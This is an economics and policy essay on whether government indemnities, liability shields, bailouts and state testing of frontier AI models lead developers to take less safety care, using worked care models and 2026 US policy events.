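# Moral hazard when states assume responsibility for frontier AI safety

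## What does it mean for a state to take responsibility for AI safety?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care against a loss when someone else bears part of it. The idea comes from insurance, and economists have since applied it to banks, hospitals and employers. It now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments have begun to do part of the work of keeping those models safe. A government can pay for the harm a model causes, guard the company that built it, or test the model before release. In each case, the company may do less about safety itself.

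In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the Trump administration's request and offered it only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first model from a US frontier developer to clear a government access process, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) reported that the clearance came from the Commerce Department.

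Suppose a developer in this position has tested its next model for months, and government testers have found no reason to stop the release. Another round of in-house tests would take several weeks while rivals sell their products, and would probably turn up little. An executive might cancel it because the government has already done the same work, or because the company can point to the government's approval if something goes wrong. Only the second motive, sharing the blame, illustrates moral hazard, but outsiders would see the same cancelled tests in both cases.

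### Moral hazard and ordinary underinvestment

Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurance. Insurers used it for a mixture of bad character and temptation, and they tried to avoid insuring people who showed it. Economists later dropped the part about character. According to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, the change came in an exchange about medical insurance. Kenneth Arrow had asked in 1963 why markets left so many medical costs uninsured. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be desirable, since patients seek more treatment when an insurer pays for it. Pauly called this "rational economic behavior" and not "moral perfidy", because everyone who buys the insurance shares the bill and each patient's extra treatment costs that patient almost nothing. Arrow accepted the point. Moral hazard can likewise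 arise at AI companies without anyone there being cynical, because it only requires that the people who set budgets respond to costs.

Economic reasoning predicts the direction in which protection changes behaviour but not the size of the change, which could be close to zero. Baker argues that economists exaggerate the effect of real insurance on behaviour, and disputes the popular lesson that less protection makes people safer. A worker with generous injury cover still has every reason to avoid losing a hand. That restraint is weaker for an AI company, since most of the people its models could harm are strangers to it, but Baker's general caution still applies.

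Companies also have reasons to spend too little on safety when no government helps them. Trout (2026) gives five in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. The companies are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the revenue. Safety research costs the company that does it but also benefits its competitors. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company benefits from the others' caution and would rather not pay for its own. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid its victims. And young organisations tend to neglect rare, very costly events. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in concluding that AI companies need insurers, but the five reasons are standard economics and do not depend on that conclusion. A small safety budget is therefore not evidence of moral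 hazard, because it might have been just as small without government help.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) separates moral hazard from other causes of inadequate care. The starting point is the level of care at which one more precaution costs as much as it is worth to society. Races, spillovers and the threat of bankruptcy move a company away from that level, usually below it. Moral hazard is the further drop in care caused by insurance. The insurer counteracts this drop by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. If these measures are strong enough, an insured company ends up more careful than an uninsured one. The same reasoning applies when a government takes the insurer's place. State help could reduce a developer's care, while the conditions attached to that help raise it by more.

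### Payment, protection and testing

When a state pays for harm, it takes over some or all of the compensation that a company would owe. The company still loses customers and revenue, its reputation suffers, its managers may face prosecution, and staff who joined to build safe systems may leave. These losses can occur without a lawsuit. O'Brien reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A government promise to pay damages would not have restored the lost sales. Even without such a promise, a company that expects a bailout can give less weight to the risk of disaster, an effect Trout calls charity hazard.

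Government-furnished security is protection that the state gives a private company against theft, sabotage or attack. Intelligence agencies might warn a developer about foreign hackers, for example, or help to guard its data centres. The company still has a strong motive to prevent theft, because a thief who copies a model takes the company's most valuable property and perhaps its lead over competitors. That motive does not extend to the harm the thief might later do with the model, which would fall mainly on the public. The company also still does much of the practical work, since no agency can decide from outside which employees should have access to which files.

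When a government tests a model, it takes on the work of looking for dangers, but the developer's losses from an accident stay the same. A developer whose model passes still owes victims what it would have owed without the test, unless a court or legislature decides otherwise. It also still faces prosecutors, lost customers and disappointed staff. The case for moral hazard is therefore less direct than when the state pays for the harm. Testing shifts some of the developer's losses only if the government's approval softens the reaction of someone who would otherwise punish the company, such as a judge, a journalist or a customer. This may happen. Raconteur, a British business publication, notes that corporate buyers may at first have taken government testing as reassurance, although the organisation that deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves.

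### Liability, indemnities and shields

Liability is the duty to pay people one has harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how it applies to frontier developers in the United States. Under the usual standard, negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every precaution. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and hesitate to add new ones. Regulators can also impose fines, and egregious conduct can bring criminal sanctions.

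Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for a company to avoid liability, and they count a departure from good industry practice as evidence of negligence. A developer that dropped its own tests after passing a government test could therefore lose in court, particularly if its competitors had kept theirs. If all developers dropped their tests together, the standard of industry practice would fall and victims would have a weaker argument. Legislatures can also change the rule by granting a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions. If one of those conditions is passing a government test, a transfer of testing also becomes a transfer of liability.

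Two other legal devices reduce what a company pays. An indemnity is a government's promise to pay losses or claims that would otherwise fall on the company. A liability shield caps or removes the company's duty to pay, whether or not the state pays instead. Suppose a model causes $10 billion of damage and the developer is liable for all of it. If the government indemnifies the developer for everything above $1 billion, the developer pays $1 billion and taxpayers pay $9 billion. If a shield caps liability at $1 billion, the developer again pays $1 billion and the victims absorb the rest. The company's retained loss, the part it pays itself, is the same in both cases, and so is its financial reason to be careful. But an indemnity gives the government an insurer's motive to inspect the company, because the government may owe $9 billion. A shield leaves that loss with future victims, who have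 little reason to monitor the company because they do not yet know they will be harmed.

Bankruptcy also limits how far liability can deter a company. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the damage it causes, so liability beyond its assets has no further effect on it. For example, a developer with $50 billion in assets might have a model that could cause $500 billion of harm. A precaution that reduced the harm to $100 billion would save society $400 billion but save the shareholders nothing, because either disaster would wipe them out. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone. The largest AI companies might survive liability for damage on the scale of NotPetya, but none could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

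Trout points out that judgment-proofness is itself a source of moral hazard, with victims or taxpayers as the unwilling insurers. It also affects how much a state promise can change the developer's incentives. If the government in this example pledged to compensate victims only for damage above $50 billion, the developer would be no less careful, because it would lose everything either way. A pledge that covers damage from the first dollar reduces the loss the developer bears, and so does a rescue that keeps the company in business.

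### Safety culture

Law and money can influence only conduct that somebody can later reconstruct. The rest depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats risk when no rule or inspector compels it to act. For example, whether an engineer reports an odd result the night before a launch, and whether a manager welcomes the report, depends on what happened to the last person who reported one. Trout thinks safety culture at AI companies is poor to begin with, and blames the overconfidence and haste typical of start-ups. A government tester could give cautious employees outside support, but it could also teach everyone else that catching dangers is the government's job. Either change would probably be slow, and safety culture could decline without any executive deciding to cut safety work.

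### What a government test covers

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It tests models with sets of questions, has experts try to break their safeguards, studies how much they help people with harmful tasks, and runs trials of models that act on their own. Government testers have access to national security information that companies lack, as CEPA, a think tank, observes. In describing its methods, the British institute said that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", gives no warranty for its feedback, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It called itself a secondary check and said it was not a regulator.

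The American arrangement is less clear. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a planned release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and officials may not use the testing provisions to require a licence. The classified benchmarks concern cyber capabilities, so a model could complete the process without being tested for whether it helps to make biological weapons. The National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not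 released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer that relied on passing these tests may know only part of what they cover.

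### What would count as evidence

To show moral hazard, a researcher has to show that a company took less care after a transfer of responsibility than it would have taken without the transfer. Health economists have come close to this standard. *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Finkelstein, 2014) surveys the work that followed Arrow. One of its conclusions, quoted by the economics website Econlib, is that Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25 percent. The estimate is credible because Oregon allocated Medicaid places by lottery in 2008, which let researchers compare winners with otherwise similar applicants who lost.

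No government has assigned AI safety tests at random. The British institute chooses models partly by how dangerous it expects them to be, so comparing tested with untested models couldn't separate the effect of testing from the danger that prompted it. Comparing a developer's behaviour before and after a government programme begins can also mislead. If the developer halves its testing period, but developers outside the programme do the same, competition is the likelier cause. It is also unclear when the programme's effect began if companies expected the help before it came.

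Looking at which work a company dropped can help distinguish moral hazard from an effort to avoid duplication. A developer that cuts its own cyber tests after a government cyber test may only be avoiding duplication, but that cannot explain cutting biological tests that the government did not repeat. Faults that government testers find are also hard to interpret, because officials may have added to the company's own efforts or the company may have left faults for them to find. OpenAI's chief executive said that the company made "many" changes to its latest models after talks with the government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026). His remark fits either explanation, and to tell which is right, researchers would need to know what OpenAI's own testers had looked for beforehand.

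Safety spending is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of care. Moral hazard should lower spending on accident prevention, whereas in medicine it raises spending because the money buys treatment. But a company's safety budget can grow simply because the company releases more models. Trout compares care with how cautiously a person drives each mile, and activity with the number of miles driven. A developer could test every model as thoroughly as before, release twice as many, and create more risk on a larger budget. A company can also spend money to reduce its legal exposure without reducing danger. Trout describes cases in cyber insurance in which lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so the company paid for expert help but learned less from the incident. More direct indicators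 of care are how long testers have with a model before release, how often their findings delay a launch, and how many serious faults outsiders find that the company had looked for and missed.

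## When would economic theory expect developers to do less?

Economists usually model accident prevention as a company weighing the cost of precautions against the losses it would bear itself. If the company spends x on precautions, an accident happens with probability p(x) and costs the company R. The company chooses x to minimize x + p(x)R, so it stops spending when another dollar of precautions would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

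As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if the developer takes no care, and each $35 million spent on care roughly halves that chance. If the developer spends x million dollars on care, the probability of a disaster is p(x) = 0.02·exp(−x/50). If it would have to pay R million dollars for a disaster, it minimizes its expected total cost by spending x = 50·ln(R/2,500), which leaves a probability of 50/R. A developer that would have to pay $100 billion spends about $184 million on care and leaves a probability of 0.05 percent. If the government agrees to pay everything above $10 billion, the developer spends about $69 million and the probability rises to 0.5 percent.

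The disaster still does $100 billion of damage. With the indemnity, the company spends $115 million less on precautions, while taxpayers take on an expected bill of $450 million (0.5 percent of $90 billion). The managers have stopped buying precautions whose benefits would go mostly to the Treasury.

The tenfold rise in risk depends on the curve chosen for p(x), and nobody knows the true curve for frontier AI. If doubling the safety budget always halved the risk, the same indemnity would make an accident only about three times as likely.

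An indemnity has a smaller effect when a disaster would also lose the developer business, because the indemnity does not replace lost sales. Suppose the disaster would also cost the developer $20 billion in future sales. Without the indemnity, it has $120 billion at stake and spends about $194 million. With the indemnity, it has $30 billion at stake and spends about $124 million. The indemnity then makes the risk four times as high, compared with ten times when compensation was the only loss.

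The effect of an indemnity also depends on the liability rule. The calculations so far assume strict liability. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and that a court can observe care perfectly and requires $184 million of spending on it. A developer with $100 billion at stake would spend exactly that amount, since doing so frees it from paying damages. A developer with only $10 billion at stake would do better to ignore the standard, spend $69 million and accept an expected payout of $50 million. Developers would start to ignore the standard once the loss they would bear themselves fell below about $37 billion. In this example, an indemnity that began at $40 billion would therefore change nothing, while one that began at $30 billion would cause a sudden drop in care.

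### Losses a company could never pay

In the care model, a judgment-proof developer worth $100 billion whose AI model could do $1 trillion of harm spends $184 million on care, whether or not the government promises to cover everything above $100 billion. If the developer had enough assets to pay the full trillion, it would spend about $300 million and cut the probability of an accident to 0.005 percent. The prospect of bankruptcy therefore makes an accident ten times as likely, even without a government promise. Government cover that starts at $10 billion reduces spending on care further, to the same $69 million as before.

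Economic theory also gives developers some reason to take more care. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a company facing bankruptcy spends money on care that it would otherwise lose to its victims, so care costs it a little less than it seems to. Trout, who reviews this literature, notes that the discount matters little for rare disasters. In the example, it equals the accident probability, about a twentieth of a cent on the dollar.

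The other, stronger refinement comes from Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who observed that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. A young developer with few assets but excellent prospects may therefore have a lot to lose. In their model, a company that mainly fears ruinous damages can take more care than society would want, but one that mainly fears running out of money because business is poor takes less care than even a judgment-proof company would, since each dollar spent on safety brings that failure closer. Trout places the AI start-ups in the second group because they operate at large losses and investors may abandon them if they fall behind.

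### Incentives that are already weak

State help can make developers less careful only if the incentive it removes was affecting their behavior. In a 2025 analysis, Trout doubts that liability is the main influence on how much care the leading AI companies take. Trout considers which of them could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could. Several start-ups could not, and the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on whether their investors put in more money. Trout also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident.

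The standard model would also predict little change in that thought experiment, because a company that investors value at several hundred billion dollars can probably raise $20 billion already. Trout's other evidence is stronger. Companies work hard to fix faults that annoy customers, such as chatbots that invent facts, because a more reliable product sells better, but they get no such reward for preventing rare disasters that mostly hurt strangers. Trout cites reports of companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them after release, and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies also have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

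Moral hazard should therefore be small for ordinary product faults, because customers punish carelessness regardless of the law. The care model shows how the other distortions can hide moral hazard or make it worse in disasters that harm outsiders.

Overconfidence reduces spending on safety. If managers believe the risk is a tenth of its true size, a developer with $100 billion at stake spends $69 million, the same as if it judged the risk correctly and had an indemnity for losses above $10 billion. If the overconfident developer also has that indemnity, it spends nothing, which leaves the full 2 percent risk. Racing has a similar effect. If delay and lost sales triple the real cost of each dollar spent on safety, spending at $100 billion falls from $184 million to about $130 million, and the same indemnity then reduces it to $14 million. A company with less than $2.5 billion at stake already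 spends nothing in the basic model, so an indemnity cannot reduce its spending further.

### Expected rescue

The same arithmetic applies to charity hazard, the effect of an expected bailout. Suppose a developer with $100 billion at stake thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state would absorb the whole loss. Its expected retained loss is $50 billion, so it spends $150 million on care and the accident probability doubles to 0.1 percent. At a 90 percent chance of rescue, it takes as much care as the company with the written indemnity above $10 billion. An unwritten guarantee has the further drawback that the state has collected no fee for it and attached no conditions.

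Developers may not believe officials who say the state would not rescue them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argued that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without relief. Trout's later analysis names two conditions for state help in AI: a disaster large enough to force an emergency response, and an industry that officials consider vital to the economy or to national security. Even without a bailout, the state might contain the damage at its own expense, compensate the victims, or award the company favourable loans and contracts. Trout adds that a disaster might instead provoke harsh regulation, and a company that expects this has less reason to count on help.

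The prospect of rescue is already a political issue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of the company's data centres (Marketing AI Institute, *Is OpenAI Already Too Big to Fail?*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a denial within hours. A year later Senator Adam Schiff was still asking Congress to rule out a rescue. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), he warned that companies and their investors may be gambling that taxpayers will save them, as in 2008.

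Friar and Schiff were talking about commercial failure, which differs from an accident. A guarantee against commercial failure could make a developer less safe by encouraging it to borrow more and build faster. But it could also improve safety by relieving the fear of falling behind, which reduces care in Evans and Gilpatric's model. Which effect would be larger depends on whether the guarantee also covered losses from an accident, and a government might find it hard to separate those from commercial losses once a large developer was failing.

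The terms of a rescue matter as much as its likelihood. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed developers into national laboratories under democratic control. If shareholders received nothing, they would lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy and have the same reason to prevent one. But if the state honoured a company's debts, lenders could lend to it more cheaply and ask fewer questions about its risks.

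Public compensation for victims raises a milder form of the same problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation schemes for AI could shift losses to the public while profits stay private. In the care model, however, a scheme reduces care only to the extent that it replaces money the developer would have paid. If the state pays victims and then recovers the money from the developer, R stays the same.

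### When the state does some of the work

With testing and security, the state contributes effort, g, and the outcome depends on how g combines with the company's own spending.

In the simplest case, public and private care add up, as when government testers run the same tests the company would have run. The developer in the example wants $184 million of care in total. If the state supplies $50 million of it, the developer supplies $134 million, and the accident probability stays at 0.05 percent. Each public dollar displaces a private one until the state's contribution, g, reaches $184 million and the developer spends nothing. Further public spending then reduces the risk. At g = $200 million, the accident probability is 0.037 percent, lower than when the developer supplied all the care itself.

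This displacement only avoids duplication. Moral hazard arises when official approval also reduces the developer's losses. Suppose the state contributes $50 million of testing, and its approval halves the damages a court would award. The developer now wants only $150 million of care in total, so it spends $100 million itself. The accident probability doubles to 0.1 percent despite the state's tests.

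Governments often hope to provide an independent check that catches faults the company missed, rather than duplicate its work. Suppose government testers would stop half of the disasters that remain after the company's own work. With the exponential curve, the developer cuts its spending by $35 million and the probability returns to 0.05 percent, so even a good independent check adds no safety. But on the alternative curve, where doubling the budget halves the risk, the same check reduces both the company's spending and the risk by 29 percent. On either curve, the company spends less because trusting the government's check gives it less reason to pay for its own.

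State effort can also make the company's own work more productive. Intelligence agencies might tell a developer which attacks to test for, so that its engineers waste less time. If such help doubles the effect of each dollar the company spends, the 50 in the formula becomes 25 and the risk halves with every $17 million.

| Company's retained loss | Spending without help | Spending with help | Accident probability without help | Accident probability with help |
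|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $9 million | $22 million | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| $5 billion | $35 million | $35 million | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| $10 billion | $69 million | $52 million | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| $100 billion | $184 million | $110 million | 0.05% | 0.025% |

Risk halves in every row, but spending rises in the first and falls in the last two, because what another dollar can achieve depends on how much the developer has already spent. A developer that has done little finds many cheap improvements, and better information makes them cheaper still, so state help complements its care. A developer that has already spent heavily reaches its goal sooner with the same help and has little left to gain, so the help substitutes for its care. In this example, state help changes from a complement to a substitute at $35 million of spending.

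Lower safety spending can therefore accompany either lower or higher risk. When the state improves the company's tools, the company cuts spending from $184 million to $110 million and risk halves. When the state instead takes over the company's losses, the company cuts spending to $69 million and risk rises tenfold.

### Models built for the AI industry

The basic model has one company and one government. AI developers also respond to rivals and to the businesses that build on their AI systems, and three groups of researchers have modelled these relationships.

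In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that use it. A travel agency, for instance, might run a booking chatbot on the provider's model. The provider can train the model to be safer for everyone, and each firm can add safety training for its own use. Accidents become rarer as the total amount of safety data used in this training grows. The firms bear the cost of accidents, while the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

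The firms in this model aim for a fixed total level of safety. When the provider's effective contribution rises by one unit, each firm cuts its own by one unit, until it contributes nothing. Total safety never falls as a result. This is the additive case again, with the provider in the place of the state. While the firms are still investing, a subsidy to them raises total safety, whereas a subsidy to the provider only shifts work from the firms to the provider. Tsoy restricts the analysis to minor errors such as toxic language or bad advice and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply mainly to everyday reliability.

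*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak safety rule can reduce total safety. A general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then improves the AI model for its own field, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either of them. If the minimum applies to the specialist and is at or slightly below the level the market would have produced anyway, the finished product can end up less safe than with no rule.

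A simplified version with safety alone shows why. Suppose each unit of safety earns $4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds one unit and makes a profit of $3, so total safety is two units. Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.9 units in total. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist must then provide all 1.9 units to stay in the market. The developer's profit rises to $3.80, the specialist's falls to $0.19, and total safety drops from 2 to 1.9. Before the rule, a developer that cut its own work would have had a less safe product to sell. The rule removed that penalty by requiring the specialist to make up the difference.

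Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules on specialists reduce safety in a broad class of games with the quadratic costs used here, while rules on the developer alone never do. Suitable minimums for both companies can make both better off. In the small example, requiring 1.2 units from the developer and 2.4 from the finished product raises each company's profit from $3 to $3.36, since each can invest more knowing that the other will not free-ride.

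Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and lack of competition and bargaining. Costs explain much of the difference. In Tsoy's model, a firm pays the same price for every unit of safety data, so it already makes up any shortfall by the provider, and a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. In the earlier model, each extra unit costs the specialist more than the last, so it makes up a shortfall only when required to. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the engineering question of how quickly safety work becomes more expensive for a company that did not build the underlying model.

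Neither paper treats the state as a participant that does safety work. But a government that committed to bringing every model up to a fixed standard would be in much the same position as the specialist under a weak rule, and developers could leave more of the safety work to it. The comparison is imperfect because the specialist can quit when the work becomes unprofitable, while a government doesn't need to make a profit and might continue indefinitely.

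The third model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), is about rivalry. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a single prize. Safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, but more capable systems may be harder to make safe. A developer's performance, now denoted p, is p = B·Xₚ^β. Its safety, s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power devoted to performance and safety, and θ measures how far performance undermines safety.

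If a developer doubles both inputs, those odds change by a factor of 2^(α−θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, they fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power for everyone is therefore dangerous when the risk from greater performance grows faster than safety (θβ > α), and helpful when it grows more slowly. Developers can use computing power for either safety or performance, so a state subsidy meant for safety can pay for racing.

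The same difficulty arises when the state subsidises only one developer. Jensen and colleagues call a developer more safety-conscious if it believes that safety is harder to achieve. They find that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically reduces the overall risk, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often increases it. A very large subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the state wishes, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can slow down.

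These results come from numerical solutions of particular cases, and they depend on the assumptions that the prize is fixed and that developers never leave the race. If a better system were worth more to its owner, even a developer far ahead of its rivals would have a reason to keep spending on performance. The model still includes a risk that is absent from the simple care model. When state support lowers the costs of a developer in a race, including the cost of security, the developer may spend the savings on performance.

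### Fines, favours and the motive to be careful

All of these models assume that people take care because carelessness costs them money. But some people take care because they think it is right, and payments or penalties may weaken that motive. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this idea at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four unchanged. The fine for being ten or more minutes late was 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, compared with a monthly fee of about $380 per child.

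Late pickups rose from an average of 8 a week at each of the six centres before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. When the researchers withdrew the fine after twelve weeks, the average did not come down, and it was nearly 19 over the last four weeks. The centres without a fine showed no such rise. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres and found the same pattern. It also tracked individual families, and the increase was largest among those who had often been late to begin with.

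Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. In the first, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that decent people do not abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. In the second, parents were selfish throughout but did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might expel the child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that this was the worst consequence, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

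The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*). Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers did not find the predicted shift in moral attitudes. People may misjudge how they would behave, so the survey does not refute the field experiments, but it does not support the explanation based on favours either. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

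Of the two explanations, the one about information applies readily to AI developers because it does not depend on guilt. A developer may be careful because it does not know how a court or a minister would react to a serious accident. Once the government announces a modest penalty, caps damages or rescues a competitor, the developer knows more about the worst that can happen, and repealing the measure would not restore its earlier uncertainty. Learning how the government reacts would instead make developers more careful if it turned out to be stricter than they expected.

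The explanation about favours applies less directly to a company, which has no conscience and whose lawyers were presumably treating fines as prices already. But official testing could still weaken the company's safety culture by relieving its employees' consciences.

The day-care experiments cannot show how likely that is. They added a small penalty, whereas state help removes a burden, and they studied parents who were spending their own money and time. At most, they support the prediction that any loss of motivation should appear first in voluntary work that neither the law nor customers reward, and that it may outlast the programme that caused it.

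## Which duties have AI companies and governments tried to hand to each other?

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused AI companies of trying to pass responsibility for their models to the government. He told a House committee on 15 September that the companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that Congress should not give them "a blank check" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers answer for what they build. Days later, on CNBC, he complained that the companies warned of a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event while asking the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

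The proposal that set off the dispute was much narrower. A few days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged developers to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Amodei wanted Washington to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked out voluntary standards.

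Developers that ask to delay their models jointly are asking for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Without a waiver, they could face prosecution or lawsuits even if they delayed for safety reasons. A waiver would protect them from that risk, but a developer would still owe the same damages to anyone its model harmed.

Bessent told the committee that the companies were offering to slow down together in return for a liability waiver. Amodei's plan differs only in what the waiver would cover, so Bessent was probably describing the same request in broader terms. His charge does have a basis elsewhere, as Bracken notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI.

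### What the companies had asked for

An amendment dated 18 June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) under Representative Latta's name, illustrates how an antitrust waiver could work. Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay because of an AI security risk would first have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the planned restriction. Companies that received information under the provision could use it only for AI security, and would need internal controls to prevent other uses. In return they would gain a defence in court, presumably against antitrust claims, since both recipients of the notice enforce antitrust law.

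Such a waiver could make developers more careful by easing the race between them. In the care model, that race cut a developer's safety spending by almost a third. According to Pringle, Bessent replied that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Each of them can, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

There are still good reasons to keep a waiver narrow. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or agree on tests that their smaller rivals cannot afford. They could also agree on a low standard, which would make it harder for a victim to show that one of them had fallen short of industry practice. Bessent raised a similar concern when he warned the committee against letting the large companies capture their regulators.

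The Illinois bill is closer to what Bessent described. It is a liability shield, so it would reduce the losses a developer bears without giving anyone an insurer's motive to inspect the company. An Illinois statute would not determine a developer's liability under federal law or other states' laws, but a company that obtained such a limit in one state could ask for it in others.

OpenAI had made a different request in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would share access and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI bills. Whether this would make developers less careful depends on which state laws it overrides. Overriding a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan ends that duty without necessarily giving it to anyone else. If the law also allows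 victims or a state official to sue, overriding it is also a form of liability relief, because it reduces the losses the developer would bear.

OpenAI's 2025 proposal also resembled the voluntary federal testing that the executive order of June 2026 later set up. That testing shifts some work to the government, but it does not shift the cost of an accident.

By September 2026 the companies were also asking the government for rules. Pringle reports that Amodei's essay called for government support to coordinate safety standards worldwide and make them legally binding. Altman told *Fortune* that governments should put guardrails around the technology. Under a binding standard, officials write and enforce the rules, but developers still pay to comply. The request for rules does not match Bessent's claim that the companies wanted the government to "absolve" them of responsibility.

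### The White House accord

Two weeks after the hearing, the administration settled on voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection. Each company promises to put safety controls on its models, monitor them internally, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports.

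All four duties stay with the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text leaves open that the four steps could become law later. Amodei, who signed the accord, said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

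The accord gives developers little direct reason to do less, because the state takes over neither their losses nor their work. It could still affect how careful they are through the courts. If a signatory ignored its auditor, a plaintiff might cite the auditor's report as evidence of negligence. A signatory with a clean report could cite it in its defence, along with the President's endorsement of the arrangement. Whether the accord protected careless companies or exposed them to liability would then depend on how strict the audits were.

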